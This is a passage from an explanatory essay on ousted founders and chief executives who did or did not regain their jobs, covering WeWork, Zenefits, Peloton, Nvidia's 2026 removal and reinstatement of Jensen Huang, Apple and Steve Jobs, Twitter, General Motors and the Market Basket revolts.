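In October SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, agreed to rescue the company. SoftBank offered to buy most of Neumann's shares, pay him consulting fees for several years and lend him $500 million to repay his banks. Aran and Pollman think his urgent need to repay the banks probably helped persuade him to accept. That need explains the buyout better than it explains his resignation, which came about a month earlier. His debts may well have worried him in September too, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

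Aran and Pollman take the generous terms as proof that Neumann's control rights gave him considerable bargaining power. He used that power to get paid but could not use it again to get his job back. Neumann sued SoftBank over the arrangement in May 2020, and they settled in February 2021, which cleared the way for WeWork to go public.

Neumann tried once to buy WeWork back, reportedly offering more than $500 million early in 2024, after the company had filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. The bid failed, and WeWork came out of bankruptcy later that year under other owners. His votes would have let him choose the board in 2019, but by 2024 he needed the agreement of WeWork's creditors, who had no particular reason to prefer him to other investors.

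### Zenefits, Peloton and some doubtful cases

Parker Conrad, the founder of the payroll and health insurance software company Zenefits, had an even firmer hold on his board than Kalanick. He resigned in February 2016 after admitting that he had written a program that let employees get around the licensing rules for insurance brokers. Investigators later found that the company had used unlicensed salespeople in several states. Zenefits had also missed its revenue targets, and the fund manager Fidelity had marked down its investment by 48 per cent. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that was its main backer, pushed Conrad to resign. He controlled three of the four board seats and could have stayed to fight, but according to press reports he used that position to negotiate instead. He left with a severance payment and his shares, including some that needed six more months to vest.

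At Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, an outside investor put pressure on the founder himself. John Foley held nearly 40 per cent of the votes and two co-founders held another 18, so together they could outvote everyone else. In early 2022, after the share price had plunged, the hedge fund Blackwells Capital began campaigning to remove him. In a presentation to shareholders, it quoted Foley saying that he was a poor manager and had little interest in the financial side of the business. Foley had also pledged about a fifth of his Peloton stake, worth more than $300 million a year earlier, for personal loans. The shares fell to about a tenth of their former value, and Goldman Sachs repeatedly asked him for more collateral. He stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 and left the board in September, which made it easier for him to sell or pledge more shares. Foley has denied that the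 margin calls were the main reason he left.

Two of Aran and Pollman's other examples may not be removals, if that word requires directors or investors to have forced the founder out. One is Matthew Salzberg, who stepped down as chief executive of Blue Apron, a meal-kit company, in November 2017, five months after its flotation. The shares were trading about 70 per cent below their offer price. But Salzberg remained a controlling shareholder, became executive chairman with a large pay rise, and stayed on the board until 2021. This looks more like stepping aside than being forced out, although weak results plainly made it hard for him to carry on.

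Ben Silbermann's departure as Pinterest's chief executive in June 2022 is also hard to classify. The image-sharing company's shares had fallen by 76 per cent, employees had staged an online walkout over alleged discrimination, and shareholders had sued its executives and directors. But Silbermann had 37 per cent of the votes, and a co-founder who had left the company had another 33 per cent. He became executive chairman and publicly endorsed his successor. Employee protests, such as the walkout at Pinterest, can weaken a founder as well as help one.

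Before Pinterest went public in 2019, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel warned that its share structure would let the founders stay in power even if they became bad for the company. Aran and Pollman point out that Silbermann resigned instead. But Bebchuk and Kastiel were describing what the founders would be able to do, and one founder's resignation doesn't prove that the next will do the same. Aran and Pollman's wider, more modest conclusion is that investors may reasonably accept extra votes for founders, because a founder who does badly will often come under enough pressure to leave, and because large gains at one company can make up for losses at others.

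Kalanick, Neumann, Conrad and Foley all stayed out, but four cases are very few. Even if half of all founders like them eventually returned, four picked at random would still have about a one in 16 chance of all staying out. Aran and Pollman did not pick these four at random, and lasting departures probably attract more attention from people writing about ousted founders. Aran and Pollman also note that an ousting can be temporary.

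These cases help show how a removal becomes permanent. None of the four founders used his votes to overturn his removal in the first weeks, when he was best placed to do so. Eldon Klaassen lost his case against Allegro partly because he had spent months cooperating with his successor. No court had to rule on the other three removals, because each founder agreed to terms that left him with less reason, or less power, to return. Kalanick and Neumann later sold their shares to an investor who wanted them gone, and Conrad took a settlement.

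### Jensen Huang's eleven days out of Nvidia

In mid-November 2026 Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, seemed unlikely to return to the company. He had run it for 33 years and owned about 3.6 per cent of it, far too little to choose its directors. He returned after eleven days, so his case belongs with Altman's among the reinstatements.

In late October, newspapers reported that Huang had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of spying on him for China. On Sunday 8 November the board opened an investigation and expressed confidence in his leadership. On Wednesday 11 November the New York Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who reported to him, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire him. The directors met late into the night without announcing a decision, according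 to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The next day, 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The announcement gave no reason and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The company said it would look for a permanent successor inside and outside Nvidia.

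It is not entirely clear whether the board forced him out. Jones later told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. But according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future as leadership crisis deepens* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the directors had met that Wednesday to decide whether to oust him. A majority of the 11 could have removed him without giving a cause. Bloomberg reported that an outside firm was already helping the board look for replacements. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the board may never have delivered an ultimatum. Still, a chief executive who resigns within hours of a meeting about his dismissal was probably forced out, so it is reasonable to count this as a removal.

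A campaign to bring him back started almost at once. On the morning of 17 November, five days after resigning, Huang wrote on X that he had made serious mistakes and would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* reports that Jones opened that evening's earnings call by telling analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026) describes this as a forceful response to the campaign. On the same call, Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent on the year before.

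Six days later the board reversed itself. Nvidia announced on 23 November that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive and as a director. Nvidia said they had met him several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that information from senior levels of the American government had made them confident he posed no risk to national security. Jones remained chair, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

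Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value between the board's announcement of its investigation and Huang's resignation, and its shares fell sharply again the following week. Some investors feared that without him Nvidia's support for the many smaller companies it helps to finance might weaken. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and many other technology founders lobbied for his return. President Trump joined them on Sunday 22 November, the day before the board voted to reinstate Huang, writing that it would be best for the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The shares rose by about a third when the board announced its decision.

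Trump said afterwards that he had convinced the board. Dan Ives, a financial analyst, thought the directors had known they had no choice. As far as the public record shows, neither man was present when the board decided. In its own account, the board mentioned the government's advice but not the share price. Directors have good reason to present a reversal as a considered judgement, so their account doesn't settle why they reversed course either. The people who had accepted Huang's resignation changed their votes within a fortnight, without a shareholder vote or court intervention.

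Kalanick and Neumann had far more voting power than Huang but did not return, while Huang came back even though he could not replace the directors himself. At Uber and WeWork, the investors whose money or cooperation the company needed wanted the founder gone. At Nvidia, many investors lost money when Huang left and expected to recover it if he returned. The complaints about him also concerned his conduct and possible security risks, at a time when sales had doubled in a year. He had kept his shares, and the board had appointed only a temporary successor, so the directors had little to reverse. This is a single case, and the president's intervention makes it unusual, but it suggests that voting control may be a poor predictor of which founders get their jobs back.

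Huang's reinstatement is less than two weeks old and could not last. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and Huang has promised to cooperate. The company is also recruiting its first chief compliance officer. Nolan adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

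## Apple and other founders who returned years later

Huang returned after eleven days to a company and a board that had hardly changed. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple after almost twelve years, the company was losing a lot of money, and all but one of the directors who had sided against him had left. Apple brought him back by buying the company he had started in the meantime, and never reversed its 1985 decision about him. A few months later it forced out its chief executive, and then gave Jobs the position.

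### How Jobs lost his power in 1985

Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in 1976. In 1983 Jobs persuaded John Sculley, the president of Pepsi-Cola's American business, to become Apple's president and chief executive. Jobs ran the division that made the Macintosh computer, which launched in January 1984. As a division head he reported to Sculley, who reported to the board that Jobs chaired.

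*Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985) is the fullest account from the time and is based on insiders who spoke anonymously. The Macintosh division had planned to sell 150,000 machines over Christmas 1984 but fell about 50,000 short. In early 1985 its sales averaged only 19,000 a month, and Apple's quarterly profit dropped from $46 million to $10 million. Most of Apple's sales and profits came from an older computer, the Apple II, whose marketing staff Jobs once addressed as the "dull and boring product division".

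Sculley gave his version of the quarrel in Greelish's *John Sculley* (2012), the transcript of an interview with a computer historian. Jobs wanted to cut the price of the Macintosh, keep advertising it heavily and put less effort into the Apple II. Sculley thought that a listed company with profit targets couldn't afford this.

According to Uttal, the directors urged Sculley at a board meeting on 11 April 1985 to make it clear that he was in charge. Sculley answered that this was hard when Jobs, one of the managers under him, was also the chairman. The board decided that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division but set no date. Sculley expected a gradual handover, but someone close to both men said Jobs treated the delay as a reprieve.

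They next fell out over Jobs's replacement. Both men had wanted Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple's French business, to join the division and eventually run it. When Gassée asked for a written guarantee of when he would take over, Jobs was outraged and began telling friends that the board would have to choose between him and Sculley. He sounded out directors and senior executives about removing Sculley, and one director told him to stop being childish. On 24 May Sculley confronted him in front of the executive committee. That afternoon Jobs tearfully told his staff that he was resigning, but they talked him out of it. Three days later he invited Mike Markkula, the vice-chairman and an early investor, to dinner but failed to win him over.

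On 31 May Apple announced a reorganisation that dissolved the Macintosh division and left Jobs with the title of chairman but no operating duties. The company said his new role included being "the champion of Apple's spirit" (Bellew, 1985, *Apple Realigns Operations to Cut Costs, Bolster Stability*).

Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder, with 11.3 per cent, but Wise (1985), in *The Palace Revolt at Apple Computer*, reported that he could count on only his own vote on the board. He could not easily have replaced the other directors either. Apple's insiders, including Jobs, held about 14 million shares, less than a quarter of the total. Even if they had all supported him, he would have needed the votes of many outside investors, who had just seen the share price fall to its lowest since 1982.

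Three accounts agree that the board chose Sculley over Jobs, but they differ on who started the move against Jobs. Uttal's sources said that the board had been goading Sculley to assert himself since December and that he held back, partly out of concern for Jobs's feelings. Sculley told Greelish that he took the dispute to the board himself, and that the directors sent Markkula to interview Apple's senior people. After about ten days, Markkula reported that Sculley was right. Mac History's *Showdown at Apple* relates the recollection of Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's designers, that Jobs was already lobbying for Sculley's removal at the April meeting. Hertzfeld had left the company by then, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. Uttal dates the attempt to late May.

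### A firing or a resignation

Jobs stayed on as chairman for another three and a half months. In July Sculley told reporters, "There is no role for Steve Jobs in the running of this company", now or in the future. He added that Jobs did have a role as chairman, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011). The Wall Street Journal and Newsweek left out the part about the chairmanship when they quoted him in September, which made the remark sound more final than it was.

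Jobs still took it as final. In *Steve Jobs Speaks Out On Break With Apple* (Lubenow and Rogers, 1985), he said that the company had moved him to a building he nicknamed Siberia, that management reports had mostly stopped reaching him, and that none of the senior executives he phoned to offer help had called back. Sculley disputed this in *Showdown in Silicon Valley* (Gelman, Rogers and colleagues, 1985), saying that he had repeatedly tried to interest Jobs in research projects but that Jobs had insisted on an operating job.

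On 12 September Jobs told the board that he planned to start a company making computers for universities. *Jobs Resigns as Apple's Chairman* (Pollack, 1985) gives two accounts of what he said about taking Apple staff. Jobs said he told the directors he would take some Apple people with him and offered to resign, but they asked him to stay as chairman and wanted to buy 10 per cent of the new firm. Markkula said Jobs had implied he would take nobody important. The next morning Jobs named the five employees who were leaving with him, among them engineers who knew about important research projects. The directors felt he had deceived them and began to discuss removing him as chairman and suing him.

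Jobs resigned on 17 September. *Apple Chairman Jobs Resigns, Citing Firm's 'Hostile' Response to New Venture* (Gray and Miller, 1985) quoted his letter, in which he complained of newspaper reports that Apple might remove him. People close to Jobs told Pollack that he was trying to avoid a forced resignation and a lawsuit.

Twenty years later, Jobs told Stanford's graduating students that he "got fired" (*'You've got to find what you love,' Jobs says*, 2005). Sculley has always denied it, and told Greelish that the board demoted Jobs, who then took a sabbatical and resigned. Arthur Rock, a venture capitalist on the board at the time, has given both accounts. O'Reilly's *Challenges in the Boardroom* quotes him as saying "I had to fire him from Apple". In a later interview, Stanford Law School's *Arthur Rock on the Early Venture Capital Decisions*, he said that the directors hadn't fired Jobs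 but had told him he couldn't run the company any more. Rock agreed when the interviewer suggested that they had demoted Jobs in a way Jobs would find incompatible with staying.

Accounts of Jobs's departure from Apple disagree mostly because they refer to different events. In the spring of 1985 the board took away the work he cared about, against his will. In September he gave up the honorary post of chairman. By both sides' accounts, the directors had been content for him to keep it until they learned which employees he was taking with him. Some later writers treat the two as one event. Cain's *Behind the Boardroom Coup That Forced Steve Jobs Into Exile* describes Jobs being pushed out as chairman in April 1985, but press reports from that June and September show that he still held the post.

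### Why Apple took him back

The decision was fairly easy to defend at first. Apple's shares rose on the news that Jobs had resigned, and Gelman and colleagues found no sign that his admirers were leaving in large numbers. The Macintosh began to sell well in 1986, once the hardware was powerful enough for desktop publishing, and Apple had several very profitable years under Sculley. Jobs had sold about a fifth of his shares over the summer, and Sculley told the Los Angeles Times (*Bitter Split at Apple Comes to Light*) that his remaining 9 per cent stake was too small for a takeover. Jobs later sold nearly all of that stake.

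Apple's board twice chose someone other than Jobs as chief executive while he was running a computer company nearby. Sculley lost the top job in June 1993. Rock says the board eventually asked him to resign, after he had spent a year commuting from the East Coast. The directors promoted Michael Spindler, another Apple executive, and in February 1996 replaced him with Gilbert Amelio, who came from the semiconductor industry.

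Jobs returned to Apple because the company needed a modern operating system for the Macintosh and its own attempt, Copland, was failing. Jobs's company, NeXT, had a good one, although its computers had been too expensive to sell in large numbers. According to The Innovation Show, a podcast that discussed Cain's book about these years, a mid-level NeXT employee made the first call to Apple, without Jobs's involvement. Apple had also been negotiating to buy a rival system from Be, a company founded by Gassée, who had once been chosen to take over Jobs's division. If Apple and Be had agreed on a price, Jobs might never have gone back.

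Apple agreed to buy NeXT in December 1996 for roughly $400 million, and Jobs became an adviser to Amelio. Apple lost more than $1.8 billion over its 1996 and 1997 financial years. In early July 1997 the board forced Amelio out after about seventeen months, with Edgar Woolard, a former head of DuPont, leading the effort. Jobs could not use a shareholding to press for Amelio's removal, because in June he had sold all but one of the 1.5 million Apple shares he received for NeXT. But the directors had a possible successor in Jobs, who was already advising the company and whose reputation had recovered with the success of *Toy Story*, made by his other company, Pixar.

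Jobs at first turned down the title of chief executive and took charge without one. Pogue, in *Book excerpt*, from a 2026 history of Apple, calls the role nameless and unpaid, and adds that Jobs got rid of most of the board. Jobs became interim chief executive on 16 September 1997, according to Poynter (2014), and dropped "interim" from his title in 2000.

The board that forced out Amelio still included Markkula, who had backed Sculley in 1985. *Mike Markkula* (Rholetter, 2024) records that he replaced Jobs as chairman that year and held the post until 1997. The other directors from 1985 had left. Rock, who was also a director of the chip maker Intel, left when Apple advertised that its new processor would "kill Intel", as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Legendary Venture Capitalist Arthur Rock* (2007). Peter Crisp stepped down in 1996, according to Business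 Today. Markkula left in the August 1997 shake-up, so the board that later formally appointed Jobs interim chief executive was one Jobs had largely picked himself.

It is harder to judge whether Apple would have done better to keep Jobs in 1985. Sculley has since said that the board should have understood that Jobs needed to be in charge. But Jobs had just missed his sales targets by a wide margin, and the NeXT software that Apple used in its recovery did not exist yet. Jobs told the Stanford students that he was fairly sure none of his later success would have happened if Apple hadn't fired him.

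### Jack Dorsey and Twitter

Dorsey co-founded the social network Twitter and was its first chief executive. In October 2008 the board replaced him with Evan Williams, another co-founder, who owned much more of the company. Dorsey kept the title of chairman and a board seat but had no part in running the business. In 2009 he co-founded Square, a payments company, which made him much better known as a manager.

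When Williams gave up the job in October 2010, the board chose Dick Costolo, the chief operating officer, to replace him. Dorsey returned in March 2011 as executive chairman in charge of products, while Costolo remained chief executive. Twitter went public in 2013. Its user numbers then grew more slowly than investors had hoped, and by early 2015 some shareholders were openly calling for a new leader. In June Costolo announced that he would leave, which he presented as his own decision. Dorsey became interim chief executive on 1 July.

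Twitter's directors looked for a permanent successor and said they would consider only people who could commit to the company full time. This seemed to rule out Dorsey, who was still running Square and did not intend to leave it, but in October they appointed him. He owned only about 3 per cent of Twitter, so he could not have forced them to. However, he had been on the board throughout and had done the job over the summer, while an outsider would have had to take over a struggling company with its famous founder watching. He stayed until November 2021, longer than anyone else has run Twitter.

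Dorsey returned more gradually than Jobs did. Each step was smaller than a direct reappointment, and the directors could have stopped at any of them. The length of his absence depends on how it is defined, because he was out of the top job for almost seven years but out of management for less than two and a half.

### William Durant and General Motors

Durant came back by a different method, without waiting for anybody to fail. He formed General Motors in 1908 by combining Buick with other carmakers, and he ran it, although other men held the title of president. He bought companies faster than he could pay for them. In 1910 a group of banks agreed to lend General Motors $15 million if he gave up management and a voting trust controlled the company for five years. In a voting trust, shareholders keep their shares but give their votes to trustees for a fixed period. Durant kept his shares and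 a seat on the board.

In 1911 Durant started another car company with the racing driver Louis Chevrolet. It did well, and when the voting trust was about to expire in 1915, he and his allies began buying General Motors shares. Chevrolet then offered to exchange its own shares for General Motors shares.

An offer like this lets a small company take control of a large one with very little cash. Suppose a founder owns 800,000 of a small company's 1 million shares. The company issues 500,000 new shares and swaps them for 51 per cent of a larger company. The founder now owns 53 per cent of the small company (800,000 of 1.5 million shares) and controls the large one through it. The swap works only if the large company's shareholders want the small company's shares, so Durant needed Chevrolet to be successful to attract them.

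By the spring of 1916 Chevrolet held a majority of General Motors, and in June Durant replaced Charles Nash as General Motors' president. Nash had not done badly, since under him and the bankers the company had paid off its loan and declared a large dividend. Durant returned because the votes had gone back to the shareholders and he had collected enough of them.

Durant lost General Motors again four years later. When car sales and share prices fell in 1920, he borrowed heavily to buy its shares and hold up their price. The price kept falling, and he owed far more than he could pay. The du Pont family's company, by then the largest shareholder, and the bank J.P. Morgan took over his debts and most of his shares. He resigned at the end of November. Adam Neumann's debts put him in a similar position at WeWork a century later. Durant founded another car company in 1921 but never returned to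 General Motors.

### How often a successor's failure gives the founder an opening

Jobs and Dorsey both returned because a successor had done badly, but neither was chosen at the first opening. Apple's board had to find a new chief executive three times between 1985 and 1997, and it turned to Jobs only the third time. Twitter's board had two vacancies after removing Dorsey and gave him the second. The founder therefore got the job in only two of five openings, even at two companies selected because their founders returned.

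Founders' successors seem to lose their jobs a little sooner than other chief executives. Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits executives and advises boards on succession, studied S&P 1500 companies in *From Founder-Led to Founder-Inspired* (2024). It found that 21 per cent of founders' successors appointed between 2015 and 2022 had left the post within two years, compared with 16 per cent of all chief executives appointed in the same period.

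Spencer Stuart does not say how many successors it counted, so the gap could partly be chance. If there were 100, the margin of error on the 21 per cent would run from about 13 to 29 per cent, which includes the figure for everyone else. The analysis also combines founders who retired happily with those whom boards forced out, and it does not show how many of the vacancies went to the founder.

A founder who stays close to the company is better placed to return when the chief executive's job falls vacant, and may also help to cause the vacancy. Spencer Stuart found that 45 per cent of departing founders stayed on as chair of the board, compared with 33 per cent of other chief executives. It warns that long-serving employees often take their complaints to the founder instead of the new chief executive. Some successors may therefore fail because the founder is still involved. This could have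 made Costolo's job harder during his four years running Twitter, when Dorsey was his executive chairman. It can't explain why Spindler and Amelio got into trouble at Apple, because Jobs was not yet involved with the company again.

The wait can also be long. Even on Spencer Stuart's figures, 79 per cent of founders' successors last at least two years. Costolo lasted nearly five, and Sculley ran Apple for eight years after Jobs resigned. A founder who hopes to return this way has to remain wanted throughout. Jobs and Dorsey both spent the time building other companies, which made them more attractive candidates than when they left.

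## Staff and customer revolts against a removal

Most of Apple's employees stayed at work when Steve Jobs lost his position in 1985. Elsewhere, employees, customers or donors have tried to make a board reverse a dismissal immediately, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave. One of the largest such revolts, in 2014 at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, won the chief executive his job back. When he lost it again in 2025, his allies campaigned for him again but failed.

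### Market Basket in 2014

Arthur T. Demoulas was an heir, not a founder. His grandparents opened the first store about a century ago, and his father, Telemachus, and uncle, George, turned it into a chain. In 1990 George's heirs sued Telemachus's side of the family, alleging that it had cheated them out of shares and diverted business to itself. The Massachusetts courts ruled for George's side, which ended up with 50.5 per cent of the company.

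*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), by the Delaware judge who had earlier ruled against Eldon Klaassen in the Allegro case, gives the fullest account of what followed. Each branch of the family appointed two of the seven directors, and the branches chose the other three together. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008 and ran the stores very well, but he saw little need for a board. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. His position was safe while one relative from the other branch voted with him. When she changed sides, his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas and the rest of George's family had a majority. They replaced two directors, and on 23 June 2014 the new board dismissed Demoulas as chief executive for failing to give it information or meet with it when asked.

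The board replaced Demoulas with two outsiders, former executives at the electronics chain RadioShack and the grocer Albertsons. Six senior managers resigned in protest. On 16 July head-office employees gave the new leaders until the next afternoon to bring him back. Two days later about 300 warehouse workers and 68 drivers stopped delivering to the stores, which soon ran out of fresh food. The company fired eight organisers, and an estimated 5,000 people came to a rally the next day.

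Many suppliers refused to fill orders, and customers began to shop elsewhere, some because the shelves were bare and others to support the staff. According to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*, some customers taped receipts from rival supermarkets to Market Basket's windows to show how much money it was losing. One director later recalled that most of the employees were on the street and that all the stores eventually closed. Other accounts describe stores that stayed open, with most of their staff still working but very few customers.

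The grocer lost most of its sales. NECN, a New England news channel, put normal sales at about $80 million a week, or $11.4 million a day. Estimates of the fall range from about 70 per cent in the first week to the 95 per cent that OnLabor cites, which would mean losing $56 million to $76 million a week, or $336 million to $456 million over six weeks. WGBH's *Grocery chain workers want their CEO back* (2014) reported an estimated loss of $10 million a day, which must refer mainly to sales, since no supermarket chain of this size makes that much profit in a day. Laster likewise found that the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

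Customers could easily leave because other supermarkets were nearby. The employees were in a much weaker position. Nickisch (2014), in *Standoff Paralyzes New England Grocery Chain, Hurts Customers*, counted 25,000 of them. They had no union, and no other employer had offered to hire them all. Managers at 68 of the 71 stores prepared a petition threatening to resign, but most of the staff put pressure on the company by stopping the chain from trading while keeping their jobs. The company cut part-time workers' hours, advertised for replacements and warned several hundred people to return by 15 August or be dismissed. Reportedly, none of those warned went back.

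Only the shareholders could overrule the board, and the majority had just installed it. The revolt could not change that, but it made their shares very hard to sell to anyone except Demoulas. Any other buyer would have inherited the boycott, whereas he could end it by returning. By late July press reports described him as the only bidder left, although the board denied this. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire urged both sides to settle. On 27 August, 65 days after the dismissal, the rival relatives agreed to sell their 50.5 per cent for about $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned as chief executive. The price valued the whole company at nearly $3.2 billion, so the relatives who had dismissed him were well paid for giving up control.

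### Whether the revolt was spontaneous

Reporters in 2014 mostly described an uprising by loyal workers. A store manager who had worked for the company for 24 years told WGBH that Demoulas visited the stores and asked about people's families, and that everyone received quarterly bonuses.

PBS's *With jobs on the line, why are Market Basket employees so loyal* includes a more sceptical view. Demoulas's rivals owned just over half of the company, so they paid just over half of anything he spent to win the staff's affection. A commentator quoted there also warned that the new owners would have to extract more money from the business to pay off the debt from a buyout, and suggested that the strikers might have had more bargaining power if they had accepted the change of control.

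The warning seems to have been wrong. Over the next decade, Market Basket grew from 71 stores to 90, its workforce passed 30,000, and its annual sales rose from a little over $4 billion to almost $8 billion. These totals don't show what happened to pay, but a company being stripped to satisfy its lenders is unlikely to have opened 19 stores. Laster concluded that the boycott helped the company in the end by making customers more loyal.

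Laster was much less charitable about how the walkout began. A senior lieutenant testified that, before the dismissal, Demoulas had asked more than once whether store managers could be persuaded to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Demoulas denied any part in the walkout. Laster didn't believe him, and compared him to Henry II, whose knights killed Thomas Becket without an order from him.

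The judge was deciding a dispute about 2025 and considered the events of 2014 mainly because they explained what the directors later feared. Still, the testimony about locking the doors is specific and came from an ally. It is also compatible with genuine loyalty among the staff. Managers could organise a halt to deliveries, but they could not make hundreds of thousands of shoppers stay away, and warehouse workers who ignored a threat of dismissal risked their jobs.

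### The second removal

Demoulas and his three sisters bought out their cousins together, through a new holding company and with $1.6 billion of debt, although the press generally reported that he had bought them out himself. Afterwards he owned 28.4 per cent of the shares, each sister owned 20.4 per cent, and a trust for their children held the rest. The sisters together had 61.2 per cent, a larger majority than the cousins had ever had, so although Demoulas had regained his job, he did not have voting control.

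The sisters supported him at first, and the new board, made up mostly of his old allies, rarely opposed him. But he went on running the company as its only boss, and called his sisters "non-working shareholders". One of them, Glorianne, wrote to him in 2020 with modest requests, such as that he attend the annual shareholders' meeting and tell the other owners about new stores, but he did not reply. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steven Collins, an investor; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, who worked in property.

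The quarrel was over how Demoulas dealt with his family and the board, not over results. In 2024 Collins wrote a report card that gave him an A for managing the business, a B for payments to the owners and a D for his handling of the family, including the succession. That August the directors asked Demoulas for budgets, a say over building projects costing more than $10 million, the chance to hear from other managers, and help finding a successor who was not one of his children. They also asked that the company not celebrate the tenth anniversary of the 2014 walkout. A large publicity campaign about the anniversary began five days later, and Demoulas did nothing to stop it.

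At a heated meeting in January 2025, he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong performance. Two said they might. In April, two people told the directors that his lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The directors then learned that he had, without asking the board, paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

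The directors had prepared for another revolt. In a 2024 options paper, Hachigian wrote that replacing Demoulas might badly disrupt the stores, but that the risk would be greater if they waited. In January 2025 he sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and he and Collins asked a recently retired manager, who doubted that the staff would walk out again. The directors also hired lawyers and three public relations firms before acting. In late May the three outsiders suspended Demoulas on full pay, together with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law, before any of them could organise a protest.

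His supporters fought back over the summer. A public relations firm he paid set up a website that called for his reinstatement and published the contact details of the directors and sisters, some of whom received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 of the company's properties to rally the staff, until the company obtained a court order against them. On 1 August the Boston Globe published an article by a retired insurance executive calling for a customer boycott, which the campaign promoted. But no general walkout followed, and the stores stayed open.

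Mediation failed, and the board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September 2025, just over eleven years after the deal that brought him back.

### The court case and where it stands

The directors immediately asked a Delaware judge to confirm that the dismissal was valid. Demoulas countersued, and the board called his accusations "outlandish and dramatic" in a statement reported by WBUR (2025). At the trial in December, he said he had realised his sisters wanted him out when the board demanded operating budgets and rejected his son and daughter as successors. "We do a lot of things here that aren't by the numbers," he testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grocery Chain CEO Claims Ouster Followed Dispute Over Budget* (2025).

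Delaware judges ask whether directors had the legal power to act and followed the correct procedure, and then whether they used that power fairly. By the time of the trial, Demoulas no longer disputed the board's power or procedure, since the bylaws let it dismiss the chief executive without cause. To show that the directors had used their power unfairly, he had to prove that they had acted in bad faith, to serve his sisters instead of the company.

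Laster ruled against Demoulas on 20 April 2026. He found that the directors had consulted the sisters and considered their wishes, as the law allows, but had made their own decision. The directors had, however, acted on rumours of a walkout without checking them, and Hachigian had altered the minutes of one meeting in a way the judge called "questionable". The law firm that investigated Demoulas and concluded that he had probably orchestrated plans for a walkout also advised the board, so its report was hardly independent. But Demoulas never disputed its conclusions, and the judge had heard the main witnesses himself. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, concludes that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive from dismissal.

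Demoulas decided not to appeal. His spokesperson told Boston 25 News that the courts overwhelmingly favour boards, and that he would continue his efforts "to set right what has gone so wrong here". In practice he would now need at least one of his sisters to change her mind or sell. Buying them out would cost far more than removing the cousins did. Collins thought the business was worth $4.8 billion in 2024, which would put the sisters' shares at about $2.9 billion before allowing for debt.

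Donald Mulligan, the company's long-serving finance chief, ran it after the dismissal. At the end of April 2026 the board named a new president, Chuck Casassa, who had started as a bagger in 1976 (Grocery Dive). It had not yet chosen a permanent chief executive (Concord Monitor, *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president*, 2026). In the autumn the chain was preparing to open a store in Scarborough, Maine, on 6 November (Dionne, *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store*, 2026). The purchase of that site had been one of the board's grievances, because Demoulas's team told the directors about it only minutes before telling the public. By December 2026 the second removal had held for almost fifteen months.

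The second revolt failed even though the same man had many of the same allies and a famous victory behind him. Several reasons are plausible. The board suspended the likely organisers before the revolt could start, and left familiar managers in charge instead of bringing in strangers. The employees also had less to fear from the new owners. In 2014 many had expected the cousins to cut bonuses or sell the company, whereas the sisters had been co-owners throughout its decade of growth. All of this changed at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

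### Founders whose supporters could not bring them back

On 18 June 2014, five days before Market Basket's board dismissed Demoulas, the directors of the clothing company American Apparel suspended its founder and chief executive, Dov Charney, citing alleged misconduct. Charney first sought more shareholder votes, borrowing from a hedge fund, Standard General, to raise his stake from about 27 per cent to about 43 per cent. In July most of the directors agreed to leave under a settlement, but it did not give Charney his job back. He became a consultant while investigators looked into his conduct, and in December the new board dismissed him and appointed an outsider, Paula Schneider, as chief executive.

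Some of American Apparel's factory workers in Los Angeles demonstrated for Charney in 2015. They had less power than Market Basket's staff because the company was already losing money and customers did not respond with a comparable boycott. American Apparel filed for bankruptcy that October. In January 2016 a judge approved a plan that gave the company to its bondholders instead of a bid that Charney supported, and Charney's shares became worthless. He started a rival company, Los Angeles Apparel.

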